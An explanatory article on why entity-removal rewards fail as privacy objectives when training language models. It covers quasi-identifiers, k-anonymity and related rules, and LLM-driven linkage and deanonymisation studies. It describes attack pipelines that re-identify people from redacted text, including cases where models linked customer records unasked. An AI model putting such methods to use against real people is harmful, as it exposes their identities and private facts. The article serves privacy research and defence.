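# Why entity-removal rewards fail as privacy objectives for language model outputs

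## What is an entity-removal reward, and what is it meant to protect?

An entity-removal reward is a score used to train language models that rises as fewer names, places, dates and similar details from a source text appear in the model's output. The source text is the document, prompt or record about a person that the model works from, such as a patient's discharge note, a court judgment or a customer's email. Developers use these rewards when they want text that keeps the substance of the source but hides who it is about, so that a hospital, for example, could share it with a research group or an outside company without exposing the patient.

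The law also gives data holders a reason to anonymise text. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* that asking everyone in a large collection of records for consent is often impractical. But under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, successfully anonymised text no longer counts as personal data, so its holders may share it freely. Medicine, law and the social sciences all depend on such records, so a model that anonymised them reliably would be very useful.

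### How a score trains a model

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment, picking one, and repeating. Its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model a prompt, sample some outputs, score each one with a program, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

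A common way of doing this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. Training then makes above-average outputs more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The scoring program can be anything that returns a number, even a simple count of repeated names. The model learns only from differences in score, so if two outputs to the same prompt get the same score, training doesn't favor either one over the other, however much they differ in ways the program doesn't measure.

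### What a detector marks

The scoring program uses a detector to find the items it counts. The detector is often a named-entity recogniser, a program that finds names in text and sorts them into fixed categories such as people, locations and times. *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* (2024) gives a similar definition. Other detectors look for personally identifiable information (PII), which also includes phone numbers and bank details.

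Some of this work is pattern matching. Microsoft's *Presidio*, a toolkit for finding and masking personal data, detects international bank account numbers by their format, the surrounding words and a checksum (an arithmetic test that valid numbers pass). It detects dates by patterns and context. Presidio also has a tag for a person's nationality, religion or political group, so the categories can extend beyond ordinary names.

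Newer detectors are language models. OpenAI (2026) describes one, Privacy Filter, that reads a text in a single pass and gives each fragment a probability for each of 33 labels. One label means "nothing to mark". Each of the other 32 pairs one of eight categories with one of four positions, according to whether the fragment begins a marked stretch, continues it, ends it or makes up the whole of it. A second step then picks the best consistent sequence of labels, so that "Ben Morgan" is marked as one person rather than as two separate words. The eight categories are private persons, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. No category covers ages, employers or hospitals.

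The filter is very good within its categories. In its announcement, OpenAI reports 98% recall on a public benchmark, which means the filter found 98% of the stretches of text labelled as personal. But recall measures agreement with the labels, not whether a reader could still work out who the text is about. OpenAI warns against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity, and Microsoft warns that Presidio may not find all sensitive information.

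Pilán and colleagues give a reason why better detection alone won't close that gap: there is no complete list of the details that can identify someone. Detectors built around entity types miss a person's appearance, profession or political opinions, any of which may help a reader identify the person. The same tools also remove too much, because they mask every date and place. In the court cases that Pilán and colleagues annotated, a substantial share of such details could have stayed without noticeably raising the risk. In the sample email in OpenAI's announcement, for example, the filter masks a product's launch date.

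### The formula, and Marta Lind

In its generic form the reward is

r = −|E(x) ∩ E(y)| / |E(x)|

Here x is the source text, y is the model's output, and E(·) is the set of entities that the detector marks in a text. The vertical bars count the members of a set, and ∩ picks out the members that two sets share. So the reward is the fraction of the source's entities that reappear in the output, with a minus sign in front. It runs from −1, when every entity survives, to 0, when none does. (For a source with no entities at all the fraction is undefined, and a designer has to add a small constant to the denominator or set a value by hand.)

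Published systems train on terms of this sort. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses almost exactly this formula to protect people whose posts and reviews a model rewrites. *Privacy-R1* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) penalises the share of a user's personal details that reaches an outside company's model. *Learning to Erase Private Knowledge from Multi-Documents for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) penalises the share of designated private facts left in documents that a model will use to answer questions.

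An invented case makes the arithmetic concrete. The source text is one sentence from a hospital record:

> Marta Lind, 81, from Norvik, was admitted to Norvik General on 3 March 2026 after a fall.

Suppose the detector tags people, places, organisations and dates, and the reward counts a repeat only when two strings match exactly. The source then has four entities: "Marta Lind", "Norvik", "Norvik General" and "3 March 2026". The detector does not tag the age. The model then produces five candidate rewrites, as it might in one round of GRPO, and their average score is −0.35.

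| Output | Source entities repeated | Score | Score minus average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marta Lind, 81, from Norvik, was admitted to Norvik General on 3 March 2026 after a fall. | 4 of 4 | −1 | −0.65 |
| Marta Lind, 81, was admitted on 3 March 2026 after a fall. | 2 of 4 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| An 81-year-old from Norvik was admitted in March after a fall. | 1 of 4 | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| An 81-year-old from the ferry town of 4,000 was admitted in the first week of March after a fall. | 0 of 4 | 0 | +0.35 |
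| A patient was admitted after a fall. | 0 of 4 | 0 | +0.35 |

The fourth output gets the maximum score even though it keeps the exact age. The detector may well tag "the first week of March" as a date, but that string differs from "3 March 2026", so the overlap is still empty. "The ferry town of 4,000" contains no place name, but anyone who knows the coast can probably tell that it means Norvik.

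The fifth output tells a reader almost nothing about the patient. It gets the same score as the fourth, and training reinforces both equally. An empty page would also get that score, so designers combine the entity term with others that reward keeping the meaning of the source. The fourth output scores higher on those terms because it keeps more detail.

Exact matching exaggerates the problem in this example, since a reward can compare meanings as well as strings. *Need to Know* (2026) describes a reward that does both because paraphrase can evade a single matching rule. A semantic test might catch "the first week of March", but it would have nothing to compare with "81-year-old" because the detector never put the age on the list.

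### Identifiers, and what the reader already knows

Research on disclosure control, or publishing data without exposing the people in it, distinguishes direct identifiers from quasi-identifiers. A direct identifier points to one person by itself. Pilán and colleagues give full names, mobile numbers, email addresses and medical record numbers as examples. A quasi-identifier can point to one person only in combination with other details. Their examples include gender, nationality, employer, city of residence, date of birth, a person's acquaintances, the number of their criminal convictions and places they have visited. In the Norvik record, the name is a direct identifier, and the age, town, hospital and date are quasi-identifiers. The fall could be one too, for a reader who had heard about it.

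Whether an attribute is a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier depends on the setting. A date of birth is normally a quasi-identifier, but in a small group it may belong to only one member, as *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) notes. In its 2023 guide to de-identifying government datasets, NIST, the US standards institute, defines a direct identifier as an attribute that singles someone out within a specific operational context, which includes whatever outsiders know or can find. A detector that looks only at the text has no access to that context.

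Auxiliary information is what outsiders know or can find. NIST gives the example of a table of medical tests that lists each patient's name and medical number, the room and time of the visit, and the result. Even if the names and numbers are deleted, anyone with a second list of rooms, times and names can match each result to a patient. Since nobody can be sure that no such list exists, NIST prefers to avoid the word "anonymization". In Norvik, the second list might be a neighbour's memory of an ambulance in early March, combined with the knowledge that a town of 4,000 has few 81-year-olds.

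### Three kinds of disclosure

"Exposing" someone can mean several things, and the literature on health data commonly separates three.

Identity disclosure happens when a reader links a text or record to the person it describes, as when the neighbour reads the fourth output and recognises Marta Lind.

Attribute disclosure happens when a reader learns a confidential fact about a person. It often follows from identification but doesn't require it. Pilán and colleagues describe a set of court judgments in which everyone of a certain nationality received the same verdict. Anyone who knows that a particular person of that nationality is in the set knows that person's verdict, without knowing which judgment is theirs. Similarly, suppose the hospital released three rewritten notes about women in their eighties from the ferry town, and all three recorded a fall. A reader who knew that Marta Lind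 was one of the three women would learn about her fall without knowing which note was hers.

Membership disclosure happens when a reader learns that a person's data is in a collection. In the heart-clinic setting of *Anonymize or synthesize?* (2024), that would mean learning that someone is a patient there. How much this reveals depends on the collection. *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* (2022) gives the example of a collection in which everyone is HIV-positive, so learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis.

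These kinds of disclosure overlap. *Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data* (2025) points out that identity disclosure in theory implies membership disclosure, because identifying someone's record in a collection also reveals that they are in it. The older statistical literature that NIST quotes has a different third kind, inferential disclosure, in which a release lets a reader estimate something about a person more accurately than before. NIST treats identity and attribute disclosure as the high-confidence cases of inferential disclosure.

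However, not every improved guess is a breach. If hospital data show that falls are common among 81-year-olds, a reader can guess something about Marta Lind even if her record was never in the data. NIST's plain-language test is whether the inference improved because that person's own data went into the release. This test can be hard to apply. *Should we synthesize more than we need* (2025), a study of artificial medical records, measured only membership disclosure because no available tool could separate attribute inferences that came from a person's own data from those that came from general patterns.

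These definitions concern what a reader can conclude from the text, not whether a name appears in it. Those conclusions depend on the reader's auxiliary information as much as on the words.

### Two routes from a person to an output

A model can expose someone by carrying over details from the source text, as in every row of the table, or by reproducing details it memorised in training about people the source text never mentions. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) distinguish the two in their taxonomy of privacy incidents. They found that 92% of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. Fewer than 8% dealt with leakage from a model's context or with the inference or gathering of personal facts.

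Memorisation is a real privacy risk, and clinical text is an obvious place to worry about it. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that models retain pieces of their data from both initial training and later fine-tuning. The two main attacks it names are extracting the retained text and working out whether a given record was in the training set, which is membership disclosure. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) describes the risk in medicine, where developers fine-tune models on patient records that the models can later repeat.

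An entity-removal reward does not penalize disclosure by that route, because the formula counts only entities that occur in x. Suppose that while rewriting Marta Lind's record, the model inserts the name and diagnosis of another patient, Jonas Berg, whose file was in its training data. "Jonas Berg" is in E(y) but not in E(x), so the overlap is still empty and the score is still 0.

The literature sometimes confuses copying from the source text with memorising training data. Shi and colleagues describe an overlap between input and output entities as a sign of memorisation, but their reward term compares the rewrite with the text the model has just read, so an overlap shows copying from that text. If the reward protects anyone, it protects the people in the source text.

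A perfect score on these rewards means that no string the detector marked in the source is also marked in the output. Privacy, however, depends on what readers can learn from the output. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for anonymisation tools, therefore calls for measuring residual re-identification risk, the chance that someone can still identify the person after the tool has run. The question is whether a higher score makes identity, attribute or membership disclosure less likely.

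## How can age, place and date identify someone who is not named?

One rewrite of Marta Lind's hospital record got the maximum score: "An 81-year-old from the ferry town of 4,000 was admitted in the first week of March after a fall." It contains no names, but it may still fit only one person. To check, we count the people who fit everything the text discloses. These people are the text's anonymity set, and their number is k. A reader with no other information has a 1 in k chance of picking the right person, which is 1 in 24 if k is 24 and certainty if k is 1.

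### From census records to hospital records

The term "quasi-identifier" probably goes back to the statistician Tore Dalenius. According to *The Role of Quasi-identifiers in k-Anonymity Revisited* (Bettini, Wang and Jajodia, 2006), he meant a set of values in census records that could re-identify one person or a group. Groups worried him because their members might collude. If three people share the same values, two of them can tell each other which records are theirs and work out which belongs to the third.

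The computer scientists Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney later tied the idea to auxiliary information.

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave the name, address, ZIP code (the US postal code), birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Many US states collected hospital data that left out names and addresses but often kept the patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Anyone with both files could match them on those three columns and attach names to diagnoses. This only works if few people share the same combination, so Sweeney estimated how many do.

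### How many people are unique?

She used summaries of the 1990 US census, which gave the number of residents in each ZIP code by age band. For each band she worked out how many combinations of birth date and sex were possible. Ages 19 to 24 cover six years, so there are 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 combinations. She counted all of a ZIP code's residents in that band as likely to be unique if there were no more than 4,380 of them, and none if there were more. By this rule, ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million). The figure was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

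Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got a lower number. He used the 2000 census, which gave the number of men and women of each age in 33,233 ZIP code areas, and he assumed that birthdays fall evenly across the year. If n people of the same sex and birth year live in an area, the expected number who share their birthday with none of the others is

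n × (364/365)^(n−1)

Golle found that 63% of people across the country had a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex. His figure for 1990 was 61%, compared with Sweeney's 87%.

Golle couldn't explain the gap, though he suspected that the 1990 figures for ZIP codes were too coarse. El Emam, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *A method for managing re-identification risk from small geographic areas in Canada*, point to a seemingly better explanation, Sweeney's all-or-nothing rule. Suppose 4,000 people aged 19 to 24 live in one ZIP code. The rule counts all of them as unique because there are enough combinations of birth date and sex for each person to have a different one. But if their birthdays fall at random, many will share a combination, and only about 40% will be unique.

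In very populous areas the rule undercounts instead, because it treats nobody as unique even though some residents are. That may be why the two studies nearly agree on counties, where Golle found that 15% of people are unique. For ZIP codes, 63% is the more credible figure, and it still means that three ordinary facts can identify most Americans.

Golle's other results are more relevant to Marta Lind, whose record gives her age rather than her birth date. Year of birth, ZIP code and sex together single out only 0.2% of people. For 90% of Americans under 50, at least 40 people share all three values. An age and a place are therefore usually fairly safe on their own, but anonymity falls quickly after 50, and Golle warns that medical data on elderly people needs much greater care. Marta Lind is 81, and her record also contains an admission date, which El Emam and colleagues list among the common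 quasi-identifiers in health data.

### What happens when details accumulate

Knowing where someone was at a few given times is usually enough to single them out in a dataset. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied fifteen months of mobile phone data on one and a half million people, with each person's location recorded by the hour, to the nearest antenna. Four of these points were enough to single out 95% of them. In *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues studied three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people. Four purchases, each with a place and a time, singled out 90% of them, and knowing the price of a purchase raised the risk of being identified by 22% on average. Making the data coarser gave little protection.

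A patient's file that lists several appointments has much the same structure, even though no single appointment is unusual.

These percentages measure uniqueness within a dataset, and a person who is unique among a million people may still match someone elsewhere in the country. A later study, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, found that the risk persists in larger datasets. Its lower bound on the risk was 22%, above the 5% that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data treats as the acceptable limit.

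Statisticians have raised the same objection to re-identification in general: since released data are nearly always incomplete, an apparent match could be somebody else. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, answer it by estimating how likely a particular match is to be right. From a sample of records, their model learns how common each value is and which values tend to occur together. This gives an estimate of p, the probability that a random person has exactly the combination in question. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else has it is then

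(1 − p)^(n−1)

Rocher and colleagues tested the model on 210 populations built from census and survey data. For US census data, they trained it on a 1% sample and looked at the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique. About 5% of those people were not unique. So incomplete data don't protect people much, since an attacker can often tell when a match is likely to be correct.

Rocher and colleagues also used the model to re-examine Sweeney's 1997 identification of the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, from his ZIP code, birth date and sex. They put the chance that he was unique at 58%, and the chance that Sweeney had the right man at 77%. The second number is higher because someone choosing between two matching people would still be right half the time. If the records had also shown that he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been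 99.8%. They estimated that fifteen demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique.

### How many people could be Marta Lind?

The same formula works for a single sentence. The rates in this example are assumed, like the town itself. Suppose that 0.6% of Norvik's 4,000 residents are 81, which makes 24 people, and that 1 in 200 people of that age enters hospital in any given week. The probability that a random resident fits both details is

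p = 0.006 × 0.005 = 0.00003

The expected number of other residents who fit is 3,999 × 0.00003, or about 0.12. The chance that nobody else fits is (1 − 0.00003)^3,999, or about 0.89. A reader who picked at random from a list of everyone who fits would be right about 94% of the time.

Few readers have such a list, so the risk depends on who is reading. Someone who knows the ages of everyone in town but nothing about hospital visits is left with 24 candidates, and a guess has about a 4% chance of being right. A neighbour who saw an ambulance outside Marta Lind's house in early March already knows that she fits, but doesn't know whether another 81-year-old went to hospital that week. There is an 89% chance that none did. If the neighbour also heard about the fall, and a quarter of admissions at that age follow a fall, the chance that nobody else fits rises to 97%.

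A rewrite that scored worse reads, "An 81-year-old from Norvik was admitted in March after a fall." It lost a quarter of a point for repeating the town's name, but it gives only the month, which covers more than four weeks' worth of admissions. Leaving the fall aside again, the expected number of other residents who fit is about 0.5, and the chance that nobody else fits is 0.59. The rewrite with the better score is therefore more likely to identify the patient to anyone who knows that the ferry town is Norvik.

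A stranger to the coast might not know which town it is. If ten ferry towns have about 4,000 people each, the stranger has to consider 40,000 residents. Then about 1.2 others should fit "the first week of March", and the chance that nobody else does falls to 0.30. So replacing the town's name protects her against some readers, but it protects her least against people who live nearby, who are also the most likely to know her.

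### The same reasoning in bits

Privacy researchers often measure identifying details in bits. A detail that a fraction p of people share carries log2(1/p) bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so singling out one of Norvik's 4,000 residents takes log2(4,000), or about 12 bits. Being 81 carries 7.4 bits and entering hospital in a particular week carries 7.6, for a total of 15 bits, 3 more than necessary. Halving 4,000 fifteen times leaves 0.12 people, the same answer as before.

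Adding bits is the same as multiplying fractions, and this gives the right answer only if the details are independent. (The 7.6 bits come from the admission rate for people of Marta Lind's age. The rate for the whole town would be lower and would give too many bits, since old people go to hospital more often.)

If the details were independent, a reward could track risk by adding up the bits that an output discloses, because an output with more bits would always have a smaller anonymity set. An equal-weight count of detected entities can't track risk this way. In the reward from the previous section, each of the four entities in Marta Lind's record is worth a quarter of a point. Her name carries about 12 bits within Norvik, while "Norvik General" adds almost nothing to "Norvik" if nearly everyone in town uses the local hospital. Deleting her name or the hospital's name raises the reward by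 the same amount. Deleting her age, which carries 7.4 bits but isn't marked as an entity, doesn't raise it at all.

The number of bits a detail carries depends on its value, so giving each type of detail a fixed weight wouldn't solve this. If 1.3% of residents are 40, that age carries 6.3 bits, while an age of 103 might fit only one person in Norvik and carry all 12. Rocher and colleagues found a similar difference in Massachusetts, where a 33-year-old is less likely to be unique than a 58-year-old.

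Even a correct sum of bits does not give the probability of identification. In a town of N people, the chance that nobody else fits an output with b bits is roughly e^(−N/2^b). In Norvik, going from 5 bits to 8 cuts the number of matching people from about 125 to about 16, but the chance of being unique stays close to zero. Going from 12 bits to 15 raises that chance from 0.38 to 0.89. The same 3-bit detail can therefore add almost no risk or a lot, depending on what else the text contains.

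### When the details are related

Real details are rarely independent, so the weighted sum can rank two outputs in the wrong order. Suppose that half of Norvik's residents have a job (1 bit) and a fifth are retired (2.3 bits), but that of the 24 residents who are 81, 23 are retired and one still works. The sum is higher for an output that describes someone as 81 and retired, which fits 23 people, than for one that describes someone as 81 and employed, which fits only one.

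| Details disclosed | Sum of bits | Matches predicted from the sum | People who really fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 81 and retired | 7.4 + 2.3 = 9.7 | 4.8 | 23 |
| 81 and still working | 7.4 + 1.0 = 8.4 | 12 | 1 |

Adding "retired" leaves her as one of 23 possible people, while "still working" would narrow the group to one. Yet "retired" adds more to the weighted sum, so a model trained on that sum would learn to remove the harmless word first.

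Sweeney reports that in 1990 the ZIP code 60602 in Chicago consisted mainly of a retirement community, and fewer than 12 of its residents were under 65. About 87% of Americans were under 65, so being under 65 carries only 0.2 bits of information on its own, but in that ZIP code it was nearly enough to identify someone. Sweeney concluded that one has to count combinations of details in the whole population, because the frequencies of the separate details don't predict how common the combinations are.

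Adding up bits of information can overstate how many people are identifiable, for a similar reason. Golle's figure for ZIP code, sex and birth date was 63% of the US population, but the post *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* calculates that the three carry 29.7 bits in total, and 29 would be enough to give everyone in the country a different combination. The post acknowledges that its total assumes independence where there is none, for example between age and sex, since women live longer. The 63% is also lower partly because people cluster. A 21-year-old man in the ZIP code of Camp Pendleton, California, shared his age, sex and ZIP code with 4,099 other men, which leaves about 11 men for every birthday.

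Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) tested this kind of reasoning in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*. If people were spread evenly over all the possible combinations of attributes, 33 bits would be enough to identify anyone on Earth, as a popular saying holds. Across 400 datasets, a model that used only the average number of bits had an error about eleven times as large as that of a model that also allowed for uneven group sizes. They also point out that even if an attack succeeds only 5% of the time on average, some people are still identifiable.

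### k-anonymity

Samarati and Sweeney turned the anonymity set into a rule for publishing data. A table is k-anonymous if every record in it has the same quasi-identifier values as at least k − 1 other records. Publishers usually achieve this by making values coarser, for example by replacing an exact age with a ten-year band. Norvik General might release the following 3-anonymous table, shown here next to the original details.

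| Original details (not released) | Age | Area | Admitted | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 81, Norvik, 3 March | 80–89 | North coast | March 2026 | Hip fracture |
| 84, Norvik, 19 March | 80–89 | North coast | March 2026 | Hip fracture |
| 88, Sandvik, 10 March | 80–89 | North coast | March 2026 | Hip fracture |
| 62, Norvik, 5 March | 60–69 | North coast | March 2026 | Pneumonia |
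| 65, Sandvik, 22 March | 60–69 | North coast | March 2026 | Heart failure |
| 69, Sandvik, 27 March | 60–69 | North coast | March 2026 | Hip fracture |

But all three patients in their eighties were diagnosed with a broken hip, so a neighbour who knows that Marta Lind is in the table learns that she broke hers. Like the three notes about falls in the previous section, this is attribute disclosure without identification, and k-anonymity doesn't prevent it. This is usually called the homogeneity problem. Bettini and colleagues say it arises from a lack of uncertainty about the private value.

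One repair is l-diversity, which requires each group to contain at least l different values of the sensitive attribute. The patients in their eighties all have the same diagnosis, so the table fails even for l = 2. The hospital could satisfy l = 3 by merging the two groups into one 60–89 age band with six patients and three diagnoses. But four of the six patients have a hip fracture, so the neighbour can still guess Marta Lind's diagnosis with 67% confidence.

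Stricter versions of l-diversity limit how common any one value can be, but they don't take meaning into account. A group with a hip fracture, a broken wrist and a head injury has three different diagnoses, but a reader might reasonably conclude that all three patients fell. Counting different values also doesn't account for how rare a condition is. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients have HIV, but half the patients in one group in its table do. The group satisfies l = 2, yet anyone who can tell that a patient is in it can raise their estimate of the chance that the patient has HIV from 1% to 50%.

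Another repair, t-closeness, deals with that case. It requires the mix of sensitive values in every group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. For unordered categories such as diagnoses, a common distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each value's share. In the hospital's table, hip fractures make up two thirds of all rows and all of the rows for patients in their eighties. The other two diagnoses each make up one sixth of all rows and none of the rows for that age group. The distance is therefore (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6) / 2 = 1/3, and the table fails if t is 0.2.

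But t-closeness removes much of what makes the data useful. If every age group must have nearly the same mix of diagnoses, nobody can learn from the table that hip fractures become more common with age. The rule also allows readers to know the overall mix. If the hospital merges its two groups, the distance between the merged group's mix and the overall mix is zero, so the table passes for any t, but the neighbour can still be 67% confident about the hip.

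### From tables to text

All three rules require the publisher to decide in advance which attributes are quasi-identifiers. *Why the k in k-anonymity does not reflect any re-identification probability* describes the publisher as selecting the columns they think somebody could match with another table. If they miss one, the k they calculate is too high. The hospital treats the diagnosis in its table as a secret to protect, but a neighbour who saw Marta Lind on crutches could use it to find her row.

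It is also hard to decide which people to count. k-anonymity compares a record with the other records in the same release, but a single rewritten hospital note has no others. The Norvik calculation counted the town's residents instead. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a similar rule, k-map, which requires each combination of details in the release to fit at least k people in a larger population. This suits individual texts better, but someone has to choose the population and know enough about it. Bettini and colleagues think k-anonymity, too, should be judged against everything outsiders could know, but they concede that nobody can list all of it in practice.

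Text also has no columns, so almost any part of it could be a quasi-identifier, including the wording. Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, indexed the words and phrases in 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They found that 60% of the distinct single words and 93% of the distinct eight-word phrases appeared in only one judgment. They apply the idea of k by having a language model reword any phrase that occurs in fewer than k documents. This stops a reader from finding the original judgment with a simple phrase search, but they note that more advanced methods that compare meaning can still find it.

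## How are texts linked to people after names are removed?

The earliest of three well-known cases of re-identification came in 1997, when Sweeney identified Governor Weld's hospital record. In 2006 the internet company AOL published a large collection of its users' web searches, with each user's name replaced by a number. Reporters at the New York Times soon traced one number to a woman in Georgia, who had searched for businesses in her town and for people who shared her surname.

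In 2006, Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It told contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that this was wrong.

Narayanan and Shmatikov's program scored every Netflix record on how well it fitted a few ratings that an attacker might know, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. It reported a match only if the best record scored well ahead of the second best. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings were enough for 68% of records if the dates were accurate to within three days. The researchers used the film website IMDb as a source of named reviewers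 and found the Netflix records of known users, which contained clues to their political views.

All three cases are linkage attacks. Someone took the details that remained after the names had gone and matched them to auxiliary information.

In Massachusetts, the match used three standard columns. The risk from film ratings is less obvious, because hundreds of subscribers may have given the same film the same rating. Narayanan and Shmatikov argued that any rating becomes an identifier once an attacker knows it, and that attackers know different things about different people.

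The effort of identifying people protected most of them. The Netflix attack required a purpose-built program and data that was already in a table, and the AOL case required reporters with time to read through searches. Language models have made both kinds of work much easier.

### What language models changed

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for up to eight facts about each user, including age, income and location. GPT-4 did best, agreeing on 85.5% of the facts with human labellers who, unlike the models, could search the web and see which forum each comment came from. The models cost about a hundredth as much as people and took less than a hundredth of the time.

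Texts can be linked to people through attribute inference, which means deducing facts that a text doesn't state. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

Staab and colleagues then ran a commercial anonymiser over the comments. It masked people, places, organisations, dates, ages, numbers and several other categories, more than many detectors cover. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Masking worked best on facts that labellers had found very easy, often because the commenter had stated them. Accuracy on those facts fell from 85% to 44%, but on facts that took some reasoning it fell only from 78% to 64%.

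GPT-4 is an old model, so the exact figures are mostly out of date. But later work with much stronger models shows the same weakness, which is that much of what a text implies remains after masking removes what it states.

To find the name of someone whose city and job they know, an attacker has to search for people who fit. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) revisited the Netflix and AOL data to test whether language models could do this.

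In a test on Netflix data, GPT-5 worked from general instructions in plain English to identify subscribers in an anonymous pool of 1,000. Given only two noisy ratings, it found the right subscriber 79% of the time, compared with 56% for the 2008 method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all the methods were above 97%. The gain in accuracy was therefore uneven, and the clearer change was that nobody had to design a matching program.

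Ko and colleagues first removed AOL search histories in which people had searched for their own names. They then picked 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. From these, a model with web access identified 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the researchers chose the 40 for being promising, we can't infer what share of AOL's users a model could identify.

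Models sometimes link records without being asked to. In one experiment, a user asked an ordinary business question about two small tables that had one customer in common. Claude 4.5 picked out that customer in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in up to 25%.

### The stages of an attack

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) divides an attack into four stages. First, a language model reads what an unnamed person has written and lists details that might identify them, such as jobs, places, interests and writing style. A search then narrows a large pool of candidates to a shortlist with similar details. Next, a model compares the shortlist with the original details and picks the most likely person. The last stage is to decide whether the match is good enough to make a guess.

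That final decision involves a trade-off between precision, the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and recall, which here means the share of people the attacker correctly identifies. An attacker who guesses only when very sure will have high precision but miss more people.

To measure either one, researchers need to know who is behind each account, and for anonymous accounts they usually don't. So Lermen and colleagues used people who had never been anonymous. They collected users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000.

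The attack found 45% of the accounts at 99% precision, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. Across the whole study, recall reached up to 68% at 90% precision. For Hacker News and LinkedIn, it was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000, so a much larger pool gave only modest protection. Identifying someone in the larger pool requires about 6.5 more bits of information, and most of the profiles the attack could match evidently contained that much extra information.

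Lermen and colleagues also split individual Reddit users' comments into two sets and tried to match them. One test used only people's opinions of films, with one set from a general film forum and the other from specialist forums. At 90% precision, the attack matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. As with phone locations and card purchases, people become easier to find as details accumulate. Another test compared users' earlier and later comments, written at least a year apart. The attack matched about a third of 5,000 users at 99% precision.

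In the most realistic test, Lermen and colleagues gave a model descriptions of 338 Hacker News users and web access, then asked it to identify them without a fixed pool of candidates. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and made no guess for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

### Attacks on real interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. The company had redacted some identifying details. The 125 scientists interviewed described recent research projects, often at length.

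Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work, and had a model with web access search for the publications. The model found convincing matches for six interviews. A matching dissertation identified the interviewee because it had only one author, while a paper with several authors only narrowed the candidates to those authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than fifty cents.

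Being identified could seriously harm some of these interviewees. Li reports that participants doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. When Li contacted Anthropic, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had redacted details as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

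Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that their system had named nine correctly. Two other matches appeared to be wrong because the transcripts contradicted the people's academic profiles, and the system gave no name for the remaining 22. They checked these results by hand because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of who took part. Ko and colleagues separately counted six matches, the same number as Li, but couldn't tell whether they were the same people.

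### AgentDoxx

Unless researchers know the real identities behind the texts, they can't tell how many people an attack missed or how much a defence helped. Wen and Li (2026) dealt with this in *AGENTDOXX* by building artificial interviews around real people. They started from r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves and answer questions about their lives and work. A language model collected facts about each person from the web pages they had linked to.

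Another model then wrote an interview in the style of Anthropic's for each of 822 people. It was instructed to include as many facts as would sound natural, and to hint at direct identifiers without stating them. About half of the facts appeared in the transcripts. Two further models flagged problems for human reviewers, who redacted remaining identifiers, and all personal names were removed before the attacks began. Human judges did no better than chance at telling the transcripts from real interviews.

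Wen and Li told language models to identify the interviewee, and tested 15 attacker configurations with different models or settings. They blocked search results from r/IAmA. The best five configurations each named 47% to 48% of the 822 people.

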